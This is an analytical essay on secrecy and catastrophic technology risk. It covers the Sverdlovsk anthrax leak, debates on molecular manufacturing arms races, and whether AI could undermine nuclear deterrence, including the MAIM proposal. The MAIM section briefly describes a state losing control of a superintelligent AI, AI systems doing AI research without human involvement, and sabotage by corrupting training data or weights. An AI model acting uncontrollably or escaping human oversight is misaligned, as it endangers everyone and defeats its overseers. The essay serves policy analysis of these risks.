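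The leak happened because maintenance workers failed to replace a filter in a vent, according to people from the programme whose accounts appear in Wampler and Blanton (2001), *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. On Monday 2 April the wind carried anthrax spores south over homes and factories. The first recorded victim fell ill two days later.

The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, in Scientific American, points out that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April. The case list in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), the study that eventually traced the source, shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. At least 27 of the people who died fell ill on 12 April or later. A prompt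 warning would have given doctors ten days or more to start these people on antibiotics.

Once they knew the disease was anthrax, health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. But the authorities also acted as if contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, which it had not. They put up posters about uninspected meat and burned meat they had seized at roadblocks, while police shot stray dogs. Giving antibiotics to patients' families would make sense if they had eaten the same contaminated meat, but after an airborne leak the people who most needed them were those who had been downwind on 2 April, many of them at work.

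Contaminated meat remained the official explanation for more than a decade. Rumours of an accident reached a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt in the autumn of 1979. By March 1980 American intelligence analysts had blamed the military site. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* gave the Soviet government's silence as one reason, since the government usually announced natural epidemics. The Soviet news agency accused Washington of lying to speed up the arms race. Foreigners could not investigate because Sverdlovsk was closed to them.

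### Tracing the source

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, at first found the Soviet account believable. The CIA had asked him to review its evidence, which he thought was weak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their version in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating contaminated meat. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their account, but the Soviet government, which was itself under suspicion, had selected that evidence.

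He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and his team could visit the city, in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, hospital lists and interviews with survivors and bereaved families. They also had a list of 68 dead people whose families the Russian government had agreed to compensate. They removed three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. Including 11 survivors, they documented 77 patients.

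The researchers then worked out where people had been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some living and some dead, and could place 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended a military reserve course at the base next to Compound 19. The course began on the morning of 2 April, so they had probably not breathed in the spores before then.

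Airport records show that between the start of the course and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it seldom did so again that month. Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. Contaminated meat would not explain why people and livestock fell ill in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory. Autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

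In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general at the Russian defence ministry, still objected that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that all the cases from a single release would have appeared within two or three days. But the government's own compensation list included five residents of Compound 19, and experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness.

The death toll is less certain than the source of the outbreak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105, and some early press reports said a thousand. Meselson and his colleagues also left open what the compound had been doing. They estimated a release small enough to have come from defensive research, which the Convention allows. American weapons experts thought the release must have been far larger, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy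 head of Biopreparat, said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

### How the programme survived

After the leak, the production work moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and later became Russia's president, believed that the plant had been scrapped. He said that the head of the KGB had got the defence minister to scrap it.

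By 1990 Soviet officials were lying about the biological weapons programme partly to avoid contradicting their earlier lies. A senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain the previous October, and the Soviet foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. According to internal papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), the defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier claims that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day. In May, after a formal British and American protest, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev knew enough about the programme to be lying when he denied its existence to Western leaders, but he depended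 on officials who also lied to him.

Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Talks on opening the military laboratories to inspectors collapsed in 1996, and three of them were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Russian officials have since returned to denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme.

### Whether secrecy made accidents more likely

The harm to expect from accidents depends on three quantities:

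expected harm = amount of dangerous work × accidents per unit of work × harm per accident

Secrecy almost certainly increased the first, at Sverdlovsk and elsewhere, because a programme of this size would have been much harder to keep going if the public, foreign governments and more Soviet generals had known about it. Secrecy also increased the third by delaying the diagnosis and misdirecting the response.

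The evidence that secrecy makes accidents more likely is weaker, since someone can forget a filter in an open laboratory too. It is reasonable to think that staff make more mistakes in plants with no outside safety inspectors, and that managers learn less from accidents whose causes nobody may discuss. But secrecy can also improve safety by pushing work into remote places. The main Soviet test site was on an island in the Aral Sea, away from spies and cities. Even there, a smallpox test in the early 1970s infected a scientist on a passing research ship. The disease reached the ship's home port and killed five people by Zilinskas's count, or three by other accounts. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002.

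One well-documented leak is too little evidence to establish an accident rate. Even if Sverdlovsk had been the programme's only serious leak after 1975, a standard 95 per cent interval for the expected number of leaks over such a period would run from about 0.03 to 5.6, a roughly two-hundredfold range. There were very probably others, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* treats further accidents in state weapons programmes as nearly certain. It also covers accidents in ordinary research and cases where someone sent out a mislabelled pathogen. Comparing raw counts from weapons programmes and open laboratories would be unfair to open laboratories, which are more likely to report their accidents. A fair comparison would also have to account for how much dangerous work each kind of laboratory did.

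Openness also has risks, which matter for any secret government project on a dangerous technology, including AI. Leitenberg says that the US Defense Department was extremely careless about publishing details of its old biological weapons, and that Soviet designers apparently copied them. The information outsiders need to judge a programme's safety is often different from what they would need to build a weapon, but officials can use the need to protect weapons information as an excuse for hiding safety information.

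### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

If biological weapons were easy to make, the greatest danger might come from the many small groups that could want them, whatever states did. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried hard to make them in the 1990s and persisted despite repeated failures. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* describes the cult's biological programme as the most extensive found outside a state. The cult succeeded only with chemical weapons, most notoriously when members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

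*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on the accounts of key insiders to examine the cult's difficulties. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, attributed much of the difference to practical skill. In remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a feel for the work that comes only from doing it. Aum's biological attacks failed. The Soviet state could train thousands of people and pay for years of failed experiments, and the accidental leak from its programme killed dozens.

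So in the 1990s, the number who could make biological weapons work was far smaller than the number who wanted them. But Aum is only one group, and a similar group might get further today because the tools of biology have since become cheaper and easier to use.

In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, as Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome* records. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, the attacks are poor evidence that amateurs had caught up with governments, because the attacker, though acting against his government's wishes, owed it his training and his access to anthrax.

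Leitenberg concludes that virtually no proliferation apparently took place from the Soviet programme, although it had 65,000 staff and the state behind it collapsed and stopped paying people properly. American and European programmes helped convert many of the civilian sites to legitimate work, and their staff gained access to check the results. No outsider has been able to do the same at the three closed military laboratories.

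## The debate over molecular manufacturing, 1986 to 2008

Nobody has ever built a molecular manufacturing system, unlike atomic bombs and anthrax plants. Such a machine would make solid objects by putting molecules where a designer wants them, and could also make more machines like itself. From 1986 a small group of engineers, physicists and campaigners argued over who should have one first, or whether anyone should. Because they had no events to argue about, they had to spell out their assumptions, so readers can check whether their conclusions follow.

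### How the technology would work

In an ordinary chemical plant, molecules react when they happen to collide. In molecular manufacturing, a tiny tool would press a reactive fragment of a molecule against a chosen spot and leave it bonded there. Enormous numbers of these tools working together could build a light, strong material, a computer or a missile. People often describe this as building "atom by atom". According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, calls that phrase technically inaccurate and does not claim that such machines could make every possible object.

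One tiny machine could make almost nothing useful, so the first machines would have to make more machines. If one copied itself every hour and all its copies did the same, there would be about 17 million after a day. Drexler originally imagined "assemblers", small self-copying machines partly modelled on living things. Later designs put the machinery inside a "nanofactory", a box that might sit on a desk.

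The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley was among those who doubted the chemistry, arguing, among other objections, that atoms would stick to the tool instead of going where the designer wanted them. An experiment in 2026 avoided this problem in one simple case. Future Timeline (2026) explains that the tool carried a pair of carbon atoms as part of its structure. The pair bonded to a prepared silicon surface, and its link to the tool broke as the tool pulled away. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a news digest for the field, reports that the researchers also built short carbon chains, but not an assembler.

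### Drexler and the leading democracies

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) expected the first state with assemblers to multiply its weapons so quickly that it could gain decisive military force before its rivals reacted. He also feared that a government whose machines did all the work would no longer need its people. He wanted the democracies to stay ahead because he thought that if one country gave up the research, another would carry on and take the lead. Anissimov, in *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, quotes Ed Regis's summary of this reasoning, which was that someone would develop the technology with or without Drexler's help, so it was crucial that the United States or another free democracy did so first. Some writers now make much the same argument about artificial general intelligence.

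A lead would also allow time to develop defences. Drexler proposed "active shields", defensive machines placed throughout the environment to find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system deals with germs.

The strategy works only if voters and courts can still restrain a government whose machines have replaced its soldiers and taxpayers. But Drexler's fear about states that no longer need their people applies to democracies too. They start with better checks on their leaders, but it is hard to know how long those checks would last.

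Democracies might also race one another. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler and two co-authors, describes a scenario in which Japan builds the first working device and keeps its methods secret. A European project soon succeeds, and the US Department of Defense funds an American one a year later. Military strategists then find more and more ways for the most advanced power to strike first safely, while defences look possible but too slow to build. None of these powers is especially hostile, and all have been at least informal allies for years, but they end up in an arms race quietly aimed at pre-emptive attack.

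### Joy's proposal to give up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reread Drexler in 1999 and decided that the dangers were greater than Drexler had thought. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000) proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His proposal covered genetic engineering and robotics as well as nanotechnology.

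Joy worried mostly about diffusion, because anyone can copy an idea, while building a nuclear bomb requires finding and refining uranium or plutonium. A small group that knew how to make a self-replicating machine might release one deliberately, or a laboratory might release one by accident. He thought active shields would also be extremely dangerous, because they could malfunction and attack the living world they were supposed to protect.

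His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He wrote that the country had realised these weapons were hard to create but, once created, would be easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy. He did not mention that the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its own programme at the same time, although Yeltsin had admitted to the programme eight years before the essay appeared.

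The American decision to give up biological weapons made sense anyway, because the Soviet weapons gave Moscow little power over the United States. Cheating on a nanotechnology ban would matter far more if Drexler was right that the technology could give a state decisive force. Joy accepted that verification would be difficult, because inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He also relied on scientists to report violations, but it took nearly two decades for scientists in the Soviet biological programme to do so.

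In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Mike Treder (2005) pointed out that China, Europe and Japan all had thriving nanotechnology programmes, so somebody would probably continue despite a ban. He also thought a ban would sacrifice too much, because cheap manufacturing could provide clean water, medical treatment and energy to people who lacked them.

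### Fast development without a monopoly

Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small volunteer organisation, in December 2002. They wanted molecular manufacturing developed as fast as was safe and responsible. In *Revolution in a Box*, an interview with Cascio (2006), they said they favoured speed because the technology was risky, and the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development.

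The founders gave five principles. Developers and governments should prevent an arms race, keep any nation, bloc of nations or multinational company from gaining a monopoly, share the benefits widely, regulate environmental effects worldwide, and guard against economic disruption and the suffering it could cause. The founders' biggest concern was military. They thought even a medium-sized country would become a superpower if it alone had the technology, and a ruthless one would probably become the only superpower.

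These principles do not cover the period after the first nanofactory works and before others have one. Treder and Phoenix thought the owner of a single nanofactory could make thousands more within a day. The first owner might therefore have an overwhelming lead before anyone could apply the rule against monopolies, and somebody would need enough power to make that owner share. According to KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix expected some kind of international administration to be necessary. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a chapter Treder and Phoenix wrote for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, suggested that international regulation might be necessary but also listed oppressive world government among the dangers.

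Treder and Phoenix doubted that keeping the technology in a few hands would make it safe. They told Cascio that even a thousand owners would bring a substantial danger of disastrous abuse, and that a million might not be very much worse. This is right only if each owner is fairly likely to cause a disaster. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, a thousand owners make a disaster almost certain. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a thousand owners create a risk of only about 1 per cent, while a million make a disaster almost certain. Nobody had any way to measure this chance. Treder and Phoenix also argued that open access would let more people design defences, which helps only if defences can keep pace with weapons.

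### From runaway replicators to deliberate misuse

The best-known danger in *Engines of Creation* was an accident. Drexler described artificial "bacteria" tough enough to outcompete real ones, which could spread on the wind and destroy the living world within days. People called this "grey goo". Joy took it very seriously, but many specialists soon came to think that deliberate misuse was the greater danger.

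In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked sudden disasters that might cause human extinction, roughly from most to least probable. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and did not calculate probabilities.

Bostrom reasoned that careful engineers could make such an accident extremely unlikely. They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. Someone who wanted to kill people would leave out all these precautions. Bostrom also thought that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so the world would probably be exposed for a time.

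In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe exponential manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarised its main point in *You have been 'grey gooed'*: factories whose parts cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. He now saw the chief danger in what people would choose to do with the technology while competing for wealth and power.

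Drexler had another reason to want people to forget about grey goo. In a letter added to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, he complained that public misconceptions about replicators had made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. His engineering argument could still be right, but it is mainly about what industry would want. He accepted that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and a terrorist might want it for the same reason that a manufacturer would not.

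The change of design also did little to reduce the military danger. A factory that can make more factories can multiply about as fast as a free-roaming replicator. And military use could bring back the risk of accidents. Bostrom compared nanotechnology with nuclear power, which engineers could in principle have used only for peaceful purposes. Instead, governments built large arsenals and kept them ready to fire, which created an unavoidable risk of accidental war.

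### Gubrud's argument about rough equals

Mark Gubrud had already argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that the greatest danger was war between countries with similar technology. He thought molecular manufacturing would let each side build weapons extremely fast, and that whoever struck first would have a large advantage, so each side would be under pressure to strike before the other.

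The speed of the build-up depends on how long the machines take to double their numbers. If two countries have the same machines and one starts earlier, its advantage in numbers is

advantage = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

Gubrud suggested that advanced systems might copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. Treder and Phoenix claimed at least a thousandfold growth in a day, which implies a doubling time of about 2.4 hours. Treder elsewhere described appliances that would produce their own weight in goods every day, which means doubling once a day. The table shows how much the doubling time matters, assuming each country has enough raw material for a billion tonnes of machinery.

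| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-hour head start | Advantage from a one-day head start | Time to grow from 1 kg to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | Leader finishes before the rival starts | 10 hours |
| 2.4 hours | 1.3 to 1 | About 1,000 to 1 | 4 days |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 40 days |

A country that noticed its rival's build-up an hour late would be badly outnumbered if the machines were the fastest kind, but with the slowest it could start a day late and still have half as many weapons as its rival. The leader's advantage is also temporary, because the leader eventually runs out of raw material and the follower catches up, unless it has been attacked first. So Gubrud was right that fast machines would be destabilising, but he expected early ones to be slower and to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid.

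His case for a first-strike advantage is strongest in the oceans and in orbit, where no border separates enemies. As both sides added more small weapons, each weapon would be closer to an enemy one. An attacker could fire everywhere at once and destroy much of the opposing force before a warning, even one sent at the speed of light, produced a response. At land borders, attackers would have to cross some distance, giving the defender a little more time.

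Nuclear weapons could remove the benefit of winning such a fight. Gubrud thought mass-produced shelters and interceptors might eventually weaken nuclear deterrence. But a country that was behind could respond by building more warheads. He estimated that any of the larger nuclear powers could build tens of thousands within about a decade using ordinary technology. He thought large nuclear arsenals ought to deter a nanotechnology war, but he could not tell whether they would.

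A simple calculation shows when fear of attack would lead to war. Let *q* be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack if it waits. Let *S* be its loss if it strikes first, and *H* its loss if the rival does. If peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected loss of *q* × *H*, so the government does better to strike first when

*q* > *S* / *H*

In a nuclear standoff, striking first is almost as disastrous as being hit. If the loss from striking first (*S*) is 90 and the loss from being hit (*H*) is 100, a government needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming before it strikes. If nanotechnology cut the striker's loss to 20, a suspicion of just over 20 per cent would be enough. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each government another reason to suspect the other. Unlike a preventive war, such a war could break out even if neither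 side expected to be weaker later.

So a large first-strike advantage does create pressure to pre-empt, but a fast build-up alone would not. Two countries could build huge arsenals in a day and still be safe from each other if enough of each arsenal would survive an attack. Treder thought such stability was unlikely because neither country could know how much its rival might produce overnight, though he accepted that this uncertainty might make some governments more cautious.

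### Whether a monopoly would be safer

Gubrud did not find it plausible that any country would get far enough ahead in nanotechnology to disarm all its rivals, since research was advancing in many places and even a few years' lead would be very expensive. He accepted that a country with a big enough lead could do it, perhaps with few casualties. A single nanotechnology power might seem safer than two if two would probably end up at war.

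A country that did get ahead would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented competitors from arising. Gubrud doubted that democratic leaders would attack a large country that had not provoked them. Truman's restraint in 1950, when the American lead in atomic bombs was still large, supports Gubrud's view.

If a balance is unstable, that is an argument for using a monopoly rather than merely having one. A country that won the race and then held back would soon face the same dangerous balance, with rivals it had already frightened. Gubrud thought fear of someone else's monopoly was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. A country that did use its monopoly would have to disarm every other power, and afterwards nobody outside it could stop its government from doing as it liked. Gubrud's argument does not show that such an outcome would be better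 than the risk of war.

Gubrud wanted an integrated international security system instead, with common rules on weapons but separate national laws. As first steps he proposed a ban on weapons in orbit, agreements on who owns resources in space and the oceans, and further nuclear disarmament. Countries would let their treaty partners monitor their territory to check that nobody was preparing a mass build-up. This could work while the machines were slow and needed large facilities. But if a printer-sized device could start an arsenal that was complete in ten hours, inspectors would have little to see beforehand and almost no time to act. Fast production would therefore make the treaty hard to enforce, and it is also what makes a balance dangerous.

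### What the missing technology shows

Some predictions of when molecular manufacturing would arrive were wrong. Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. Phoenix said in 2003 that molecular manufacturing might arrive in as little as ten years, by 2013, and that there was very little doubt it would come within thirty, by 2033. Umbrello and Baum still thought in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that the technology might not be feasible at all.

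Forty years without an assembler are some evidence that it is impossible, but how much depends on how hard people tried. Suppose that in 1986 someone gave even odds that the technology was possible, and thought that if it was, it had a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2026. The chance that it is possible should now be

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent

If a lack of funding meant that even a possible technology had only a 20 per cent chance of arriving by now, the same calculation gives 44 per cent. Drexler's complaint about the taboo supports the higher figure. But funders may have stayed away because chemists had looked at the designs and thought they would not work.

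The predictions about war and monopoly were conditional, so the absence of a nanotechnology war does not test them. Gubrud made one prediction that fits what happened. He expected no race until assemblers seemed about five years away, and thought scepticism would probably limit research until then. A government that had taken the early dates seriously could have done harm. For example, an American crash programme in the late 1990s might have led other countries to arm themselves against a monopoly that was not coming.

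Gubrud's argument may also apply without assemblers. He thought that artificial general intelligence could create the same instability by running mines, factories and armies without people, since a fully automated industry could build more of itself. But he expected ordinary factories to multiply much more slowly than molecular ones. If ordinary factories doubled once a year, a country with a month's head start would have only about 6 per cent more equipment than its rival, so neither side would have much reason to rush into war.

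## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Mark Gubrud thought large nuclear arsenals ought to deter a war fought with molecular manufacturing, but he was not sure they would. Writers on AI have the same doubt. The United States, Russia and China each keep a second-strike force, so a rival with much better AI could not conquer any of them without putting its own cities at risk. If AI could remove that risk, the leading country might come to dominate all others, including those with nuclear weapons.

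### What a second-strike force does

The political scientist James Fearon makes the sceptical case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection that Jim Mitre and colleagues edited for RAND, an American research organisation. He starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before 1945 such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it. The United States now has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it cannot safely invade the country or make its government stop developing nuclear weapons.

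Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between two nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and may outbid its opponent if it cares more about the outcome. Better drones and a bigger economy, which help a great deal in a conventional war, are therefore much less useful in a nuclear crisis.

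To change this, AI would have to protect the leader from retaliation. It might help the leader destroy enemy weapons on the ground and at sea, shoot them down in flight, or stop the launch orders from arriving. Destroying most of a large arsenal would not be enough. Suppose a country has *n* hidden launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance *p* of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

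*p*ⁿ

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each. These figures assume that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others. In practice the outcomes are linked, because a single fault in the attacker's plan could spare many launchers and a breakthrough in detection could expose them all.

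### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are. They think AI might also locate the missiles that countries hide by driving them around on trucks.

Fearon replies that an attacker who found the weapons would still have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation that nobody can rehearse. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer, and that defenders can make it harder with decoys. If submarines could no longer hide at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not follow,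 though the submarines would have much less room to hide.

These countermeasures take time, and *Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research. A sudden leap might leave a rival with no time to respond. But the leader would also need time to build and install its new sensors and weapons, and to train people or robots to use them. The defender has the easier task because it can deter an attack by keeping a few weapons safe, so the attacker has to find nearly all of them.

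### Missile defence

The second possibility is a defence that stops every missile. Fearon thinks this is even harder than a disarming first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit can change course at random, and cheap decoys can multiply the objects a defender has to track. A country can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Other countries could smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields, although smuggling a nuclear bomb would be much riskier.

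Fearon says a state would need either a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. Combining the two could work even if each were less effective. Suppose an attacker destroys 95 of 100 launchers, each with one missile, and its defences stop 90 per cent of the missiles that remain. The chance that nothing gets through is then 59 per cent. The same defence facing all 100 missiles would have about a one in 38,000 chance of stopping every one. Moderate progress in both could therefore make a first strike look much more attractive, although in this example the attacker would still have a 41 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Bombs already hidden on the attacker's territory would escape both the strike and the defence.

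### Cyberattack on command systems

An AI system that broke into the network carrying launch orders might disable a whole arsenal at once, so cyberattack is a worry even for a country with hundreds of well-hidden launchers.

The main countermeasure is an air gap, which keeps a computer physically disconnected from outside networks. Some launch orders have to travel by radio, but Fearon thinks strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could probably protect them. Crews could also program missiles before launch so that the missiles need no further instructions. Damage to a command system would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians repaired the system.

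Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces. He considers mind control on that scale fanciful. Ordinary bribery and blackmail are more plausible, but an attacker would need to compromise many people without any of them reporting it.

His case is strongest for countries with several kinds of well-hidden weapons. He does not claim that every arsenal is safe, and a country with a few missiles at known sites would have good reason to worry.

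### How a false belief could start a war

A government cannot test whether its deterrent would survive a superintelligent attacker. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Each side would then feel pressure to strike first, as Gubrud feared would happen with nanotechnology weapons.

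AI could make such fears hard to dispel, because inspectors can count missiles but have no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack might have disabled some of a country's weapons before a crisis without its leaders knowing. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Some of the countermeasures are dangerous too. Nobody can call back a missile that needs no instructions after launch. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident or be stolen. The American bomber that dropped two hydrogen bombs on North Carolina in 1961 was in the air because of a similar fear of surprise attack. A government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike might also let a computer decide whether to retaliate. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think automation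 might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind.

In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs sent prices plunging within minutes. He also notes that the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, while AI could transform the situation in weeks or months.

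Fearon thinks a state is unlikely to plan a first strike and more likely to launch one out of mutual fear during a crisis. The prospect of a monopoly could therefore make accidental nuclear war more likely, even if nobody could ever achieve the monopoly.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act well before a rival's AI can threaten their deterrent. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which each state knows that others will sabotage any bid it makes for sole dominance through AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the superpowers.

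A rival would have two reasons to sabotage the leading state's work on superintelligence. The leading state may use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the AI, which may then endanger everyone. The rival does not have to decide which danger is greater before it acts.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a series of steps, each more drastic than the last:

1. Spies read the messages of an AI company's staff and find out what it is building.
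2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

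To deter a rival's bid for dominance through AI, a state must be able to tell it from ordinary business. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts most emphasis on one sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The paper describes 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. From outside, a building full of chips doing this might look much like one that answers customers' questions, so spies or inspectors would need to know what the chips were running.

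A state must also be able to do enough damage to a rival's data centres. The paper argues that it can, because the largest ones stand above ground, where nothing can yet protect them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The paper proposes that states agree not to bury them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It also recommends that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals inspect them, and explain in advance what they would attack.

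The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2023 as a way to enforce an international moratorium. Yudkowsky wanted countries to agree to the moratorium first, whereas MAIM can begin without an agreement.

### Objections to MAIM

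The critics doubt that a state would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Developers might also spread their work over many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a recursion is a clear enough threshold for an attack, and that some vagueness can help. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and no country has tested that limit.

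Hendrycks and Khoja report Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too short for rivals to react. They reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier thresholds for acting if necessary. But if Abecassis is right about the speed, states would have to attack while a project still looked fairly ordinary, and they would make more mistakes.

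In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry about attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy that makes sabotage normal could still lead to more mistaken attacks. Whether it would depends on how much inspection states accept in return, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer little evidence that a leading state would let its rivals inspect it.

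Another objection from Rehman and colleagues concerns motive. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that carries on and suffers sabotage loses much the same thing, so it might as well carry on. Let *V* be what it would gain by finishing, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *D* any further damage from the attack. If stopping is worth nothing, carrying on is better when

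(1 − *s*) × *V* > *s* × *D*

If the state loses only the project when it is sabotaged, the further damage, *D*, is zero, and any chance of success makes the project worth continuing. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, *D* must be more than a quarter of the value of what the state hopes to gain to deter it, which could be a great deal of damage when the prize is superintelligence.

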